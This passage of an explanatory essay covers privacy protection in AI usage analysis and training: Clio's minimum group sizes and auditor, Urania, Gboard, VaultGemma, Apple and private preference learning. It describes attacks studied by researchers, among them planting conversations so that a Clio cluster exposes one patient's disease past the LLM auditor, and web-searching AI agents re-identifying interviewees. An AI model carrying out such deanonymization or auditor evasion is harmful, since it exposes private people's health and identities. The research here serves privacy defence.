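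Anthropic doesn't publish the minimum group sizes for Clio. It also keeps k secret, because people running many accounts could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimums and the auditor, and a few authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts.

### Testing Clio's privacy

Anthropic's definition of private information covers individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The auditor rates text from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3 is acceptable and applies to text that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people.

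In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor rated about 10 per cent of the raw conversations as private, 1.5 per cent of the single-conversation summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right 98 per cent of the time on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, design their own studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only aggregated results, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic then gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from the cluster descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026)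 reports that the team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes "substantially" in response.

The Imperial team worked only from published results and could not influence the data. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a stronger attacker, who plants conversations in the sample. A minimum count relies on the contributors to a cluster being separate people. If the attacker supplies most of the conversations, the cluster can meet the minimum while containing only one genuine user.

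The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using public chats mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and five symptoms and tried to learn the patient's disease. With Claude models running the system, the attack revealed the disease of 26 of 100 patients when the sample contained 1,000 chats, 8 with 10,000 chats, and 2 with 100,000.

Across four families of models, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top rating. Its explanations for some of these ratings were that the descriptions contained no names and that the symptoms were common. The auditor rates each description without information about what a particular reader already knows, so it can miss combinations of ordinary facts that identify someone. This weakens the evidence from Anthropic's first test, which relied on the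 same auditor.

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, because it publishes the sampling period only after a study and the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study in advance. The falling success rate suggests that the risk to any one user is very low in a sample of 250,000, but an upper limit on that risk is hard to set.

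### Minimums in published usage studies

Public minimums differ in whether they count users or conversations. Annamalai and colleagues report that OpenAI, in its study of how people use ChatGPT, published only results that combined at least 100 users. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, requires at least 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a US state, according to Baselight, which hosts a copy of the data.

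A minimum of 100 users would keep the forty patients from being reported as a separate group, but a minimum of 200 conversations would not, because the pilot had 540 chats. The Economic Index minimums may be meant mainly to make the percentages reliable. With 200 conversations, a percentage has a margin of error of up to about 7 points, which is tolerable for comparing countries.

Readers can again work out withheld figures by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium frustration. The system withholds the third category, but a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a further disclosure. Ritchie made a similar argument about tables. It is stronger here because the sample is random, so a deckhand who knows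 that the pilot uses Claude can't tell whether any of her chats were among the 250,000 sampled.

Anthropic counts it as a harm if the data reveals a sensitive fact about a small, recognizable group, such as a local religious congregation, but it sets no fixed size for such a group. Narrowing a cluster to twenty people matters less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. Considering how sensitive the topic is makes more sense than setting a single minimum for every topic, but it requires someone to judge each case. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before sharing the data.

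### Doing the same task with noise

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions, so nobody can calculate how much it might reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced the steps that rely on instructions with steps that satisfy differential privacy, the limit on one contributor's influence that the Census Bureau used in 2020. Urania works as follows:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, and software turns the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
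2. A version of k-means with added noise places the cluster centres, so that no single conversation has much effect on where they are.
3. Urania counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the count, and skips the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
4. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the summaries and chooses up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
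5. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The last model never sees a conversation, so it can't repeat one. The keyword list also needs protection, because a rare drug's name on it would reveal that somebody had mentioned that drug. Liu and colleagues therefore built the list from public chats, or kept a word only if a noisy count showed that enough conversations contained it.

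Urania also has a minimum count, but applies it to each cluster's size after adding noise. The noise sometimes lifts an empty cluster above the threshold, and Urania then gives it random keywords, so an analyst may read about a topic that nobody discussed. The Census Bureau set its minimum of 22 to avoid a similar problem with empty groups.

### What happened to small topics

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of conversations. They built this version themselves because Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code, and they left out the minimum group sizes and the auditor. The experiment therefore measures how much noise worsens the results compared with clustering alone, not compared with Clio's full set of protections.

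They treated the simplified Clio's topics as correct and measured how many of them Urania also found. They also asked a model which system's description better summarized a conversation. The total ε in the table is the sum of the amounts Urania uses for the cluster centres, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics also found by Urania | Urania's description preferred |
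|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not tested |
| 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 64% |

At the strongest setting, Urania produced about 300 clusters instead of 3,700, and 92 per cent of the topics disappeared. Even that setting allows one conversation to change an attacker's odds by a factor of 148 in the worst case.

As ε fell from 17 to 14, the number of cluster descriptions fell by 11 per cent and topic coverage by 36 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Small topics are the most likely to be left out, because a few dozen conversations have little influence on where the algorithm places a cluster centre once it has added noise.

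The preference scores do not reflect this loss. The model preferred Urania's descriptions about as often when 8 per cent of topics remained as when 72 per cent did. When it rated the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list, and suggest that human judges might be more likely to notice such errors. A language with fewer speakers is even less likely to be on the list.

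Suppose the forty patients sent one chat each and did get their own cluster. At the strongest setting, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, because one chat can contribute five keywords. Among 200 keywords, noise alone would typically produce a largest count of about 23. A keyword that fits all forty chats would stand out, while one that fits ten would be hard to distinguish from noise. Urania would hide what a few of the patients asked about but could still publish what they all have in common, so group disclosure remains possible.

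### Which method resists attacks better

Liu and colleagues ran a simple membership test with 100 invented conversations, one of them about a medical problem. They ran each system 100 times with the medical conversation and 100 times without it, then checked whether the published descriptions revealed its presence. The AUROC was 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. With so few runs, chance can easily change an AUROC by 0.04, so this experiment can't show that Urania leaks less.

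The attack with planted conversations gives clearer evidence. Annamalai and colleagues tried it on a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible diseases, which is the worst case for the patient. The table shows how often the attacker was right when the published description appeared to reveal a disease.

| Models running the system | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
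| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

An ε of 25 gives almost no theoretical guarantee, since it lets the odds change by a factor of about 72 billion. The noise still made the attacker's answers unreliable, because Urania sometimes published a disease that nobody in the cluster had. The 2020 census similarly had a weak theoretical guarantee but good protection against the attack that researchers tried.

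Clio's minimum applies to accounts, which is an advantage over Urania, whose privacy unit is a single conversation. Under Urania, someone with ten chats in the data has an effective ε of 50 even at the strongest privacy setting tested, and the pilot with her 540 chats has practically no guarantee. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of everything one user wrote to future work.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to make and edit pictures with Nano Banana, Google's image model. Researchers have also proposed alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods for this task that offer a strict guarantee. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) presents a newer design that takes the possible topics from public or other outside data,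 so the noise affects only which ones appear and how common they seem. This avoids searching private text for topics, but a topic missing from the outside data, as a rare disease might be, could never appear.

### The interview transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with 1,250 people about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Of these people, 1,000 worked in a range of ordinary jobs, 125 were creative professionals and 125 were scientists.

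In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists using widely available AI models that can search the web. Of the 125 transcripts, 24 mentioned published work, and the models found the publication for six of them. Li confirmed these matches by hand. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. For the others, the list of authors left only a few candidates. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

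Removing names failed because a research project can identify a scientist almost as well as their name can. Many people may work in a field, but only one team has used a particular method on a particular problem and obtained those results. The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project, and its follow-up questions brought out more details. Publications link those details to names. The pilot's job and illness are just as distinctive, but no public index connects them to her.

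The size of the pool gave the scientists little protection, since each transcript was a separate record from one person. A scientific specialty is also far smaller than the 100,000-person areas that the Census Bureau required for its individual records. Some scientists had also said things that could harm them, such as criticisms of colleagues or doubts about their own technical skills.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested withdrawing the transcripts or asking for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been free to leave out identifying information. It called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and it clarified the dataset's description but kept the data online. Consent is a fair reason to publish, as it is for the farmers who waive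 protection of their figures. But Li points out that the interviewer had told the general workforce group that their answers wouldn't be personally attributed to them. For sessions after 23 March 2026, whether Anthropic shares data with outside researchers depends on choices participants make during the interview, where the session offers them.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the test to all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them. Of these candidates, 61 were named individuals and most of the rest were the dataset itself. The candidates are unconfirmed, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify. The risk may grow as scientists publish work that was unfinished when they described it.

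### Whether minimum counts apply to training

Anthropic applies minimum counts when it analyses conversations for research or to see how people use its products, according to the company's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. The conditions it listed in October 2025 for training on consumer chats did not include a minimum number of users. Chats could enter training if the user allowed it, if the company flagged them for safety review, or if the user opted in some other way, such as by joining a testing programme. It is unclear whether any other developer requires a minimum number of users for training.

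The forty patients' chats could therefore be too few to appear in a report and still be used to train a model. The same is true of interviews, since Anthropic may use people's answers to the AI interviewer to improve its models and keeps them for up to five years.

A developer could apply a minimum before training by using a system like Clio to cluster the chats by topic, count the accounts in each cluster, and leave out chats in clusters that are too small. This would partly solve the problem of deciding what to count in free text, and it would catch questions that only the patients ask. But the pilot's chat would probably be in a large cluster about medicines and pregnancy, so it would pass the minimum, and the developer would train on all of it, including the mention of the ferry.

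## Adding noise while learning from users

Private training could protect the pilot's chat where a minimum count for topics would not. The developer keeps every chat, limits how much any one contributor can change the model, and adds enough noise to hide the remaining change. The finished model then has a differential privacy guarantee, as the 2020 census tables did.

### A round of private training

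The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds a cap and noise to every round of ordinary training:

1. Software picks contributors at random.
2. For each contributor, it calculates an update, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would make the model fit that person's text better.
3. It measures the length of each update (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the length exceeds a cap C, it multiplies the update by C / length.
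4. It adds the updates together, then adds random noise from a bell curve to the total for each weight. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is a setting called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the number of contributors, changes the model accordingly and starts the next round.

In a table of counts, one person can change a figure by at most 1, so the agency knows how much noise it needs. One chat could change a model by any amount, so the developer has to cap the change. Every round uses some of the privacy budget, and accounting software calculates the total ε. Random selection keeps the total lower because an attacker can't know which rounds included a given person.

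### How much forty people can teach a model

Suppose the forty patients are among 1 million users. The developer samples 1,000 users per round, caps each update at length 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum, and trains for 2,000 rounds. On average, 0.04 patients appear in each round, for a total of 80 appearances over the run. If the patients' updates all have length 1 and point the same way, they add up to a signal of 80. The noise partly cancels from round to round, so its standard deviation grows only to √2,000, or about 45.

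| | Appearances in 2,000 rounds | Signal divided by noise, at best |
|---|---|---|
| One patient | 2 | 0.045 |
| Forty patients | 80 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 patients | 8,000 | 180 |

Real updates point in many directions, because the patients also write about their children and their jobs. If only a tenth of each update concerned the disease, the ratio would be 0.18 for forty patients and 18 for 4,000. The model would learn about the disease from the larger group but learn almost nothing about it from the smaller one.

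At these ratios, an attacker who knew exactly which change to look for could detect it with an AUROC of at most 0.51 for one patient, which is hardly better than guessing, and 0.90 for something all forty share. Sampling 10,000 users per round instead of 1,000 would raise the group's ratio to 18 and the single patient's to 0.45. The group's best possible signal is always forty times that of one member, so the developer can't strengthen it without weakening each member's protection.

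### Gboard, where the guarantee covers a phone

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word using small language models trained on what people type. The training uses federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update from its own text and sends only the update. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes rounds of at least 6,500 phones, with noise of seven times the cap on each phone's total contribution to a round. The privacy guarantee covers all of a phone's rounds, so a person with one phone has a guarantee for all of their typing.

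Phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so Google can't choose them at random. It uses a related algorithm that relies on limiting how often each phone takes part, which is easier where there are more phones. With about 830,000 phones in Portugal and 6,500 per round, a phone's turns could be at most about 128 rounds apart, but in practice the minimum gap was 54. The table gives ρ, the measure the Census Bureau used for its budget. A smaller ρ means a stronger privacy guarantee.

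| Next-word model | Estimated phones (millions) | Most rounds one phone joined | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 8 of 530 | 1.86 |
| English, UK | 2.38 | 4 of 980 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 3 of 1,900 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 6 of 1,290 | 1.14 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3 of 3,600 | 0.45 |

The smallest population got the weakest guarantee, but a larger population doesn't always get a stronger one, as in India's case, because the settings also matter. All five values are below the 2.63 that the Census Bureau used for its redistricting file.

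Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google had launched more than 30 such models by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. An ε of 0.994 lets one person's data change the odds of any output by a factor of up to 2.7, and an ε of 13.69 by a factor of up to almost 900,000. Google reached the lower figure for Portuguese in Brazil by using more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds and limiting each phone to two rounds, which required at least 12 million phones. For Spanish in Latin America, Google reached the same figure by training one model on users from several countries.

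Training for a minority language can't draw on additional users in this way. With 6,500 Gboard users, it would need all of them in every round, and forty patients would be too few for even one round.

The keyboard also can't suggest words outside its vocabulary, which holds 10,000 to 20,000 words in these models. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate private method for finding new words, with an ε of 0.315 for US English. The method looks for words that people type often, so the name of a drug that only forty people take would probably stay out of the vocabulary.

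Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 every Gboard model in production that trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. Larger models, such as the one behind Gboard's proofreading, are difficult to train on phones, so Google trains them on artificial text. A small, privately trained model helps estimate which artificial examples most resemble real typing, and Google gives those examples more weight. Users therefore influence the large model through the small one, which has learned little from rare groups.

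### VaultGemma, where it covers a piece of text

Google trained VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. Its technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2.0. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. Long documents are split across several sequences, and short ones share a sequence.

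The developers tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples by giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near-copies, whereas every Gemma model trained without noise showed some. The guarantee reduced the model's factual knowledge. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without noise, answered 40 per cent correctly.

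VaultGemma's privacy guarantee treats each sequence as if a different person had written it. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM*, say that protecting whole users would be better wherever a developer knows who wrote what. This wasn't practical for web pages, but chat services know which account each conversation came from.

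Suppose the pilot's 540 chats had been in VaultGemma's training data, one per sequence. The data's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and each of the 100,000 rounds drew about 518,000 of them, so an average sequence appeared four times. The noise was 0.61 times the cap in each round and accumulated to 194 times the cap over the whole run. One chat's signal would be at most 0.02 times the total noise, but if all 540 chats pushed the model the same way, their combined signal could reach about 11 times the noise. The model could therefore learn what she kept repeating even though the guarantee for each chat still held.

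The formal guarantee weakens in the same way, from ε for one sequence to kε for k of them. The small allowance δ grows too, to as much as

k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

At VaultGemma's settings, the group-privacy bound on δ exceeds 1 once a person has contributed 12 sequences, so it no longer guarantees anything. More careful accounting gives a tighter bound, but still no useful guarantee for someone who contributed 540.

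The remedy is to combine everything a person wrote into one update before applying the cap, as Gboard does with each phone. The noise then has to hide a person's whole contribution, so accuracy drops more at the same ε. Even this protects the pilot only against leaks from her own chats. If five other patients mention her treatment in theirs, the limit for that fact is 5ε.

### Apple, where rare prompts never appear

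Apple says that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It collects data with noise added to learn which requests are common, then uses those requests to test and improve its models. In 2025 Apple described how this works for Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". The company checks whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on a random selection of phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone sends either a true answer or a random one, so a single answer can't prove whether the fragment appeared on that phone.

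Suppose Apple polled a million phones about the name of the patients' drug and 1 per cent of them returned a yes at random. That would produce about 10,000 false answers, give or take 100. Forty true answers would be too few to detect against that variation, but 400 would be enough. In practice, Apple adds enough noise that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can find it. Apple doesn't publish the ε, so outsiders can't compare the strength of its guarantee with Google's.

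For longer texts such as emails, Apple first has a language model write artificial messages on many topics. It sends numerical representations of these to phones, and each phone reports, with noise, which one is closest to its owner's recent emails. Apple then uses the most frequently reported messages as a basis for training and test data. Phones might often report a message about tennis, but they would rarely report one about the patients' drug, even if Apple had included it.

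Of the three methods, Apple's is most like a minimum count. The forty patients' requests never reach the company in a usable form, which protects the patients well but also prevents the company from improving anything for them.

### Facts that the whole group shares

A guarantee for individuals doesn't hide what a whole group shares, as the example of the clinic with 14 patients showed. Forty people with an ε of 0.994 each have a combined ε of about 40, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 10¹⁷. The guarantee has to allow this, because a model that couldn't reflect anything its users had in common would learn nothing from them. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma has essentially no knowledge of a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

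Researchers call deliberately recovering such facts property inference. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese and colleagues (2015) trained many models on data with and without a chosen property, then trained another model to tell the two kinds apart by their weights. This could reveal, for example, whether a speech recognizer had been trained on speakers with an Indian English accent. They pointed out that differential privacy for single records doesn't prevent this attack.

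In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on conversations between patients and doctors, then tried to recover facts about the whole dataset, such as how common a condition was. In one attack, they prompted a model to write many patient messages and counted those with the trait in question. In the other, they trained stand-in models on data in which they had set the trait's share, then used the frequencies of certain words to estimate its share in the target model's training data. Both attacks succeeded against several models.

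Such attacks work only if the group's signal is still detectable after noise is added. In the example above, private training would only weakly protect something all forty patients have in common, and would not protect something 4,000 patients have in common.

### Who pays for the noise in accuracy

Private training reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that the accuracy of image and text classifiers fell much further for under-represented groups. A model that classified gender from photographs was already less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap.

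Both the cap and the noise reduce what the model learns from unusual users. A model fits unfamiliar text badly, so these users' updates tend to be long. With a cap of 1, a typical user's update of length 0.8 passes unchanged, but one of length 4 from the pilot loses three quarters of its effect. The noise is the same size for every group, so it obscures signals that come from only a few people. One would expect this loss from Feldman's theorem on rare examples.

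Later studies found that the size of the gap between groups depends on how the developer trains the model. Farrand and colleagues (2020) found gaps even with mildly imbalanced data and loose privacy guarantees. But de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, found that choosing a model design suited to private training usually narrowed the gaps or left them much the same. Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, found that noise widened the gaps in ordinary training but narrowed them when training gave priority to the group the model served worst.

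These remedies help groups whose signal is strong enough to use. The forty patients provide too little signal, and a developer who gives their updates more weight has to add more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

Language models pose a further problem because they answer even when they have learned nothing. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI products and related topics, most of them too recent for the model to know. They then had the model write articles on those topics and checked each claim against the originals.

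| Model | Share of claims that were right |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model learned nothing measurable about the new topics but still generated text about them. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The model retained almost all its knowledge from before fine-tuning, so the noise mainly impaired its learning of new and rare facts, which are what the patients' feedback would supply.

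The team also tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. They trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. A larger dataset would allow less noise relative to the signal, so these thresholds don't carry over to a commercial chat model. But they suggest that five patients who pass on the same advice would have little effect at a strict privacy setting.

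### Private learning from preferences

Developers who learn from preferences can choose where to add the noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add it only while training the reward model, a single small layer on top of a fixed public model that scores answers. When a user asks something, an unmodified public chat model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The chat model never trains on the private data, so the reward model's privacy guarantee covers everything the user sees.

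Each method was trained on 32,000 comparisons and tested on 8,000 others to see how often it favoured the answer that people had chosen. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the reward model only | 58.9% | 59.7% |
| Noise in reward model and chat model | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Noise in direct preference learning | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the team scored its own method by the reward model's ratings and the other two by the probabilities the chat model gave each answer. Even the best result is modest, and it hardly improves as ε rises, which suggests that the small layer limits it more than the noise does.

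The noise protects the reward model, which would otherwise retain traces of its training pairs. But the method can only choose among answers that the public model would write anyway, so it cannot produce what the pilot's consultant told her if the public model never writes it. In one of the team's examples, a user asked for a businessman's phone number. The reward model picked an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

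The privacy unit is one comparison, with its question and both answers, so a patient who rates many answers has a weaker guarantee. Cho and Sun's theory shows what it would cost to protect the whole person. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in quality is at most

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

where n is the number of comparisons and d the size of the trained layer. The second term is the price of privacy, and it is 1/(nε²) times the first. With 600 comparisons from the patients and an ε of 1 for each comparison, it would be negligible. To give the pilot an ε of 1 for all her 540 comparisons together, each one would need an ε of 1/540, and the price of privacy would be 486 times the ordinary loss.

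If the developer first kept at most five comparisons per patient, 50 would remain. Each comparison would need an ε of 1/5, and the loss added by privacy would fall to half the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss would be 12 times as large because n is smaller, but the total loss would still be about 27 times lower. The theorem holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect, not its size. They support limiting each person's contribution before adding noise.

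Other researchers protect only the choice. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), Wu, Thareja and colleagues flip each recorded preference at random with probability

1 / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this reverses about 27 per cent of the choices. If 36 of the forty patients prefer long answers, about 27 will appear to prefer them, so a reader can't be sure about any one patient but can still see what the group prefers. This may be enough to protect paid raters who judge other people's questions, but it doesn't protect the pilot, whose secret is in the question.

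### Noise compared with removing identifiers

As with the census, attacks show how such guarantees hold up in practice. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports membership tests on a 1-billion-parameter model after private fine-tuning. The strongest attacker had also trained an imitation model on similar data. Without noise, this attacker scored an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 on average. At ε = 8 it scored between 0.73 and 0.78, although the guarantee at that setting permits almost perfect detection. An attacker who had only the public base model for comparison scored 0.51 to 0.55.

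At ε = 0.1 the strongest attack still scored 0.61 to 0.64. A guarantee that strict mathematically limits the average score to about 0.55, so these scores must be too high. One likely reason is that the team reported the best result from a search over attack settings. The figures for ε = 8 may be somewhat high for the same reason.

Marek and colleagues also found that fine-tuning data leaked more when it resembled the model's pretraining data, even without overlap. This is mildly reassuring for speakers of a rare language, but the finding concerns whole datasets and doesn't show how exposed the most unusual person in one would be.

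Most developers rely on removing identifiers. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with private training. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name as a planted secret. Some of the 100 appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. After fine-tuning two models, the researchers measured how readily each produced the secret when continuing the patient's record or answering a question about the patient.

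Removing names, addresses and other identifiers gave little protection. At high repetition, the models revealed the drug about as readily as after ordinary fine-tuning, because the filter removed only identifiers and a drug isn't one. Private training at ε = 8 resisted even 64 copies, where the formal limit would be ε = 512, which is almost meaningless. But it left the models worse at predicting ordinary medical records than most of the other methods did.

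The best balance came from instructing a language model to rewrite every record before training and replace any rare detail that could identify the patient. Stronger rewriting models generally protected the records better. This method has no mathematical guarantee, and the rewriting model has to read the original records.

Rewriting could also harm the patients in a way that the tests would miss. In the example Zhao and colleagues give, the rewriting model kept the patient's high blood pressure and tooth decay but replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer medicine that treats neither. The team measured accuracy on ordinary records, where such swaps matter little. If the same instruction replaced the one drug that treats the forty patients' disease, the assistant would learn something false about the subject the patients had tried to correct it on.
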